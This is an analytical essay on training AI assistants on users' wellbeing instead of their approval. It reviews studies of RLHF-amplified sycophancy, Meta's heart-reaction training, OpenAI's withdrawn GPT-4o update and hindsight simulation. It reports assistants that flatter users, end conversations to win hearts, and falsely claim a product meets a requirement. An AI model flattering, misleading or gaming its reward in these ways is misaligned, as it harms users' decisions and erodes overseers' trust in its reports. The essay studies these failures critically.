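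The number of people needed depends on how much the suggestions differ. The standard error in the British trial suggests that changes in wellbeing had a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the forecast differences had a standard deviation of 0.1, then 2,190 people split evenly between A and B would give $d$ a standard error of about 0.17, small enough to tell good forecasts from useless ones. If the forecast differences had a standard deviation of only 0.03, the same precision would take about eleven times as many people. Recruiting people who face major decisions would therefore help, because the choice of advice could make a larger difference to them.

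The participants' own forecasts would show whether the model knows something they don't, and researchers could also use them for the forecaster-or-experiencer test.

The woman with the job offer could take part in such a trial. She would be randomly assigned one of two suggestions from a model, perhaps to spend two weeks in the new city before deciding or to ask her current employer for a raise first. She could ignore the suggestion, but most people in the British trial said they had followed the advice they got.

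## Training a model on estimated welfare

Three quarters of the people in the British trial said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, but it had no measurable benefit for their wellbeing. A developer could change the reward to favour advice that helps people over advice that appeals to them. This would require a score for how much each answer helps, and training would push the model towards any answers that were scored too highly.

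### From ratings to rewards

Once a reward model has learned from raters' choices to score answers, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the adjustment works perfectly, the trained model gives an answer $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{original}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to explain how a mild bias among raters can become a strong habit in a model. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear when the facts or good judgment point the other way.

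Suppose a model is equally likely to answer the woman with the job offer with encouragement or with candid doubts, and 60% of raters prefer encouragement. As with the everyday scenarios, the gap between the two scores depends on how many raters agree, so the reward model scores encouragement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The trained model then encourages her 88% of the time with $\beta$ at 5, and 98% of the time with $\beta$ at 10.

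Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with $e^{\beta r}$ among the original model's answers. Because the exponential gives very high rewards disproportionate weight, a few flattering answers with such rewards can make flattery more common, even if the reward model prefers honest answers on average. Something similar happens without further training if a developer has the model write several answers and shows the user only the one with the highest reward.

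Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreeing with a user's false belief, just large enough to stop such agreement from becoming more common. This is practical when someone can establish that the belief is false, but nobody can look up whether the woman is right that she would make new friends quickly.

### Approval is a forecast

A rating at the end of a conversation comes before most of the consequences. If the woman gives a thumbs-up to an assistant that told her to take the job, she is predicting that the advice will turn out well. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, treat such a rating as the utility she expects, given what she believes after the conversation:

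$$\text{rating} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U \mid \text{user's beliefs after the conversation}\,\right]$$

Here $U$ is how well things really turn out for her. The assistant can raise the rating by giving advice that improves $U$ or by making her more optimistic about it. Making her more optimistic is often easier, and people are unreliable at forecasting their own feelings even when nobody is influencing them.

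### Meta's training on "love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on its users' approval, using the "love" reactions, or hearts, that people can attach to a message from Meta AI. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose this signal partly because new users who gave hearts to a larger share of the messages they received were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week.

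Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a chatbot message would get a love reaction (a heart). Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in love reactions when real users tried each version. Meta hadn't directly trained any of the ten versions to get love reactions.

The researchers then trained a model for hearts, alongside rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). They compared three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts.

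| Weight on hearts | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. To get them, the chatbot became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and started ending conversations for no reason. In one example, it replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

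People often close a conversation with a heart, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The reward model had learned this correlation, but saying goodbye doesn't make a conversation better. A model trained on estimated life satisfaction could go wrong in the same way, by producing what satisfied people mention instead of what makes them satisfied.

The 0.95 correlation couldn't have revealed this problem, because it came from chatbots that weren't trained to maximize the reward model's score. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. They warn that long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict than hearts.

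### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness and safety. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not be the only cause of the sycophancy.

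Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but it scored well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI, which had no pre-release test for sycophancy, launched the update. Users' approval had served both as a reward in training and as evidence that the training had worked, so it was unlikely to expose the flaw in the reward.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice that users soon regret. But users can stay satisfied for months with an assistant that keeps making excuses for them, so long-term satisfaction with a product is not the same as wellbeing.

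Newer models also give in to users. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressed eight models for its preferred answer over five messages. The share of conversations in which a model was sycophantic ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). These rates are probably well above those in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured ones that had already done so in a model.

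Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced Gemini's sycophancy rate to 7%. But on separate scenarios, the share of conversations in which Gemini ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared rose from 5.5% to 42%. A third set of instructions, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, reduced Gemini's sycophancy rate to 25% without making it colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules, so they may work less well elsewhere. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have chosen the accuracy instructions without noticing that Gemini ignored or misrepresented users more often.

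### Rewarding a simulated feeling

If approval is a poor guide to wellbeing, a developer could instead reward an estimate of how the user feels. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, used this approach to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in conversations with simulated users. Each user had a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. The simulator updated the user's emotion score, from 0 to 100, after every reply, and the final score was the reward.

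Qwen's average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, about level with GPT-4o's. But another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in both training and testing, so the result shows that Qwen learned to please these simulated users. Real people may react differently.

Wang and colleagues call the rewards verifiable because the simulator derives each score through set reasoning steps. This may make the scores consistent, but not necessarily accurate. Even an accurate score would only measure how someone feels when the conversation ends. In the month-long British study, relationship-seeking models slightly improved people's mood after conversations but had no detectable effect on their emotional health.

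### Rating with hindsight

Liang and colleagues propose letting the evaluator see the consequences before giving a rating. Exposing real people to the results of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so a language model simulates the consequences. The researchers call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. In their main experiment, it trained a shopping assistant as follows:

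1. Create a simulated customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features of three televisions, but the customer can't.
2. Have the customer question the assistant and then buy one of the televisions or nothing.
3. Simulate what happens next. The customer might get home and find that the television doesn't have 8K resolution.
4. Repeat this at a second shop. Show an evaluator both conversations and their outcomes, and ask which shop gave the better service.
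5. Train the assistant on 10,000 such comparisons, just as if they were ordinary ratings.

Training on immediate feedback leaves out the third step. Adding it changes whose beliefs the rating depends on:

$$\text{hindsight rating} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U \mid \text{simulator's beliefs about the world}\,\right]$$

The researchers defined true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase didn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one example, two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,860 and $1,438, and a third, whose resolution was unspecified, cost $1,010. An assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that the cheapest one had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 one, which gave the customer a utility of 1.

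The table shows average results for Llama-2-7B, a small open model. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of them must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Hindsight feedback made the average outcome positive, though far from the maximum of 1. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern.

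Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use assistants trained in the two ways. At the end of the conversation, people rated the two almost equally on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3.74 for immediate feedback and 3.69 for hindsight. Once they learned whether their purchases met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for immediate feedback and 0.43 for hindsight, and the share of buyers who would return the item was 64% and 23%. People couldn't tell at the time which assistant was misleading them, so collecting more end-of-conversation ratings would not have solved the problem.

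### The simulator's own forecast

Hindsight training also relies on a forecast, but the simulator makes it instead of the user. In the shop, the simulator can forecast mostly by comparing the customer's requirement with the product's features. For an assistant that advises on job offers, it would have to estimate how satisfied the woman would be a year after moving.

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator don't give the assistant a reason to mislead anyone, because what the assistant says can't change them. This is true if the simulator isn't given the conversation. But the assistant can still gain by steering users towards choices that the simulator overrates. Suppose the woman's life satisfaction would be 7.0 if she stayed and 6.8 if she moved, but the simulator wrongly predicts 7.5 for moving. Training would reward the assistant for persuading her to move, which it could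 do without telling her anything false.

The length of the simulation matters as well. Liang and colleagues prove that if the future counts for less by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step, then after $N$ steps the part of the outcome still missing is at most

$$\gamma^{N+1}$$

of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. With steps of a month and a $\gamma$ of 0.95, up to 90% could still be missing after one month, 51% after a year and 4% after five years. A short simulation would be enough for a television, but the effects of moving to another city could take years to show. The simulator's forecasts would probably also get worse the further ahead it had to look.

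Another weakness appeared when a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A 950-dollar machine and a 770-dollar machine both had them, but the assistant claimed that only the more expensive one did. The customer bought that one, and it met the requirement. The hindsight covered only the product the customer had bought, so it couldn't reveal that the cheaper one would have met the requirement too. Similarly, the woman might be content in the new city and never know that she would have been happier at home. A simulator could show an evaluator both lives, but it would have to estimate the difference between them correctly.

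### Which errors matter

Some errors in a welfare estimate are harmless and others get worse with optimisation. If $v$ is the true value of an option for a person, the estimate can be written as

$$\hat{v} = a + b\,v + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise.

Without noise, the best option still ranks first as long as $a$ and a positive $b$ are the same for every option. A shared $a$ matters only if a system uses a fixed cut-off, such as offering help to everyone below 5. A shared $b$ of 0.5 could make a benefit look too small to justify its financial cost.

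If $b$ differs between goods, a model can recommend the worse option. Suppose a young man can take a job now, which would raise his life satisfaction by 0.6 points through a higher income, or get a degree, which would raise it by 0.3. A model with a $b$ of 0.5 for income and 1.5 for education estimates the gains at 0.3 and 0.45, and recommends the degree. It would favor education whenever the true gain from income is less than three times the true gain from education.

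These numbers are invented, but most of the models tested on the World Values Survey in 2025 gave too little weight to income and too much to education. The weights can also change with the format, since models' ratings of sums of money depended heavily on whether the sums were presented alone or together. If the young man follows such a model's advice, the mistake is limited to one person, but a system trained on the model's estimates would recommend the degree to everybody in his position, and its reward would keep rising as it did so.

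Noise does its damage when a system picks the option with the highest estimate, because that option has usually had a lucky error. If all the options are equally good, and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's estimate is too high by

$$\sigma\,c_n$$

on average. The number $c_n$ is 1.54 for 10 options, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

The table assumes noise of 0.5 points. The last two columns are for options whose true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.2. All gains are relative to the average option.

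| Options | Apparent gain if all are equal | Apparent gain if they vary | Real gain if they vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.75 | 0.24 |

Searching through more options finds slightly better ones, but the apparent gain grows much faster than the real one. Suppose a system compares 100 jobs for the woman, and the upheaval of any move would lower her wellbeing by 0.3 points. The best job appears to be 1.35 points better than an average one, so the system recommends it. The job actually adds only 0.19 points, so after the upheaval she is 0.11 points worse off than if she had stayed in an average job at home.

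The problem is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. If 100 options are equally good, but a model's errors are small for the 50 familiar ones (0.2 points) and large for the 50 unusual ones (0.8), the option with the highest estimate will almost always be an unusual one. A strongly optimised system would therefore tend to recommend the kinds of options that the model estimates least accurately.

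A developer can correct for this by shrinking each estimate towards the average, and shrinking the noisier ones more. In the table, multiplying the apparent gains by 0.14 gives the real ones. But finding the right amount of shrinkage requires data on real outcomes, which researchers could collect in randomised trials. Averaging many of the model's answers reduces only the errors that change from one answer to the next, so if the model is always wrong about the same job, the average will be wrong too.

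### An opt-in wellbeing mode

Anderson and colleagues base their case for a separate wellbeing mode on how people choose advisers. We trust a good mentor or therapist partly because they will tell us things we don't want to hear. Companies that charge by use or aim to keep users coming back have little reason to build an assistant like that, since some users may be better off using it less.

In their proposal, users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. If the assistant disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why in terms of that user's goals, and the user could overrule it or switch modes.

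They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's mixed signals. Telling her that the other person is probably just busy is a fine answer once, but after several weeks it can keep her from facing the truth. No rating of a single answer would ever penalise it. They describe three kinds of training signal that could, from cheapest to most expensive:

- scores for things that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as whether an answer helps someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's perspective
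- a model that predicts from a partial conversation how things will turn out
- comparisons between whole conversations, based on what people report weeks or months later

The option that takes the fewest resources could easily fail the same way hearts did. Good conversations may often include answers that help people see another perspective, but those answers may not be what makes the conversations good. Anderson and colleagues say researchers would first have to validate such scores against real outcomes.

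One objection is that better product design would be enough, without any change to training. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep counteracting whatever the designers add. The FIGS results support the objection more than this reply suggests. Instructions alone cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models that received the balanced version, although the tests didn't measure whether anyone's life went better.

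### Paternalism

Critics of a wellbeing mode worry that it would impose a company's idea of a good life on users. Anderson and colleagues answer that the mode would be optional and that users could see its aims and overrule it. They admit that some of the problem remains because defaults and labels also steer people, and they want outsiders to audit those choices.

Opting in is a good answer for a user who wants a coach to hold her to a goal she set herself. It is a weaker answer when the mode changes the goal. If the woman asks for help planning her move and the assistant estimates that she would be better off staying, it could mention the estimate once and then help her move. But if its reward depended on her later wellbeing, it would score higher by continuing to argue or by making the new city sound worse. A developer would have to forbid this separately, since a hedonist reward has no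 term for letting people make their own mistakes.

### Delayed and sparse outcomes

Even a company that wanted to train on real outcomes would get very few of them. Most people won't answer a survey six months after a conversation, and those who do will have had many other experiences in between that could also have affected their wellbeing. The British trial needed more than 2,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, and working out which sentence of a conversation had helped would take far more people.

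Collecting such data also raises privacy concerns. Anderson and colleagues suggest brief, voluntary follow-ups, which developers would use for evaluation at first and for training only after validating them. They add that companies already optimise for engagement and that nobody audits the long-run effects on people's lives.

A forecast can help with the delay without replacing the real outcome. Anderson and colleagues mention potential-based shaping, a technique that rewards each turn of a conversation for the change it makes in a predicted outcome. Let $\Phi_0$ be the prediction before the assistant says anything, $\Phi_1$ the prediction after its first answer and so on up to $\Phi_T$, and let $Y$ be the wellbeing that the person later reports. The rewards then add up to

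$$(\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + (\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \dots + (Y - \Phi_T) = Y - \Phi_0$$

All the predictions cancel out except the one from before the conversation, which the assistant can't influence. If the model wrongly predicts a gain of 0.4 after an answer, the assistant gets 0.4 too much reward and loses it when the real report comes in. Bad predictions can slow training, but they don't change which behaviour is best.

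This works only if $Y$ is an actual report. If a developer saves money by using the last prediction in place of the report, the total becomes $\Phi_T - \Phi_0$, and the assistant can raise it by exploiting the predictor's mistakes.

### Whose wellbeing?

The woman's father depends on her living nearby, so an assistant that considered only her wellbeing could recommend a move that harms him. One alternative is to add up the wellbeing of everyone affected. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives this some support. If a system and all the people it serves satisfy the standard axioms for rational choice, and the system prefers an outcome whenever everyone else does, then its utility has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

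$$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n$$

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that people don't satisfy the axioms, and that we can't simply assume a common unit for comparing people's utilities. They also think that no company or government has an incentive to build an impartial system, and that a single system powerful enough to optimise everyone's welfare would give its makers a dangerous amount of power.

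Anderson and colleagues make the more modest suggestion of optimising for the user and adding limits on harm to others. This needs much less accuracy, because the model only has to detect that the woman's father could be left without care and raise this with her, rather than measure her gain and his loss on the same scale. But limits can miss small harms that add up over many users, as when thousands of people each see a little less of their relatives.

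### Norms instead of an objective

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reject a welfare-based objective for a general assistant, even one that served only one person. They think a single score suits narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people trade quality against price. For larger decisions, some options may be impossible to rank, and people's choices can change their values. A woman who moves for work may come to care more about her career, and neither her old values nor her new ones are obviously the right standard for judging the move.

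They argue that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. When a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make an informed choice and stays neutral about which option is best. It doesn't pretend to know the answer or "try to optimize that person's life".

They mainly criticize using preferences as the goal, and a hedonist could agree with much of that criticism while still wanting an assistant to make people happier. But the worry that some options can't be ranked applies to any single score, including one for wellbeing. A developer could account for this by having the model report a range or decline to choose when the options are close.

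An assistant that follows norms would still need welfare estimates. To help the woman make an informed choice, it has to tell her how people tend to feel a year after such a move, and a bad estimate could mislead her even if the assistant stays neutral. But she can question that estimate and set it aside, whereas a training objective based on such estimates would shape every answer without her seeing it.

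Norms can also make poor training targets. Pulipaka and colleagues score conversations against ten rules about honesty and support, but advise against training on the scores because a model would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the rules. Someone also has to decide which norms are good, and could sensibly do so by checking whether people do better with assistants that follow them. Norm-based and welfare-based training are closer in practice than in theory, since the coach that Anderson and colleagues propose is also a role with rules that the user can choose to accept.

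### How accurate the estimates need to be

Evaluation is the least demanding use of welfare estimates. A company that wants to know whether a new version of its assistant serves people better can average the estimates over thousands of conversations, which removes most of the random error. Errors that favour one version, such as a bias towards cheerful answers, remain after averaging, and a company that tests many versions and releases the highest-scoring one is optimising for those errors. Han and colleagues recommend using their heart score to approve releases only alongside checks on safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch because of testers' doubts even when the metrics look good.

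A warning signal has to identify individuals, so it must rank people more accurately, especially those who are doing badly. If estimates correlate at 0.5 with people's own ratings, only about a third of the people a model places in the least satisfied tenth would belong there. That may be accurate enough if the assistant responds by slowing down or asking whether the user would like to talk to someone, as Anderson and colleagues suggest, but it is far too inaccurate to justify contacting an employer or the police.

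If welfare is one of several terms in the reward, the sizes of the estimated effects matter, because the system will trade welfare against the other terms. Meta's experience suggests keeping the weight small. But even with a weight of 0.1 on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" nearly tripled, although the reward also included a term for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness, so that charm can't make up for a useless answer. A developer could apply the same condition to estimated welfare.

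If estimated welfare were the sole objective, the estimates would have to be right about how every kind of good affects every kind of person, including in unusual cases that the system seeks out because the estimates are high. The shopping experiments could reveal a gap between satisfaction and true utility because the researchers had written the formula for true utility. A developer optimising for people's whole lives could check the estimates only against what those people later reported, and some of the worst mistakes would take years to appear in the reports.
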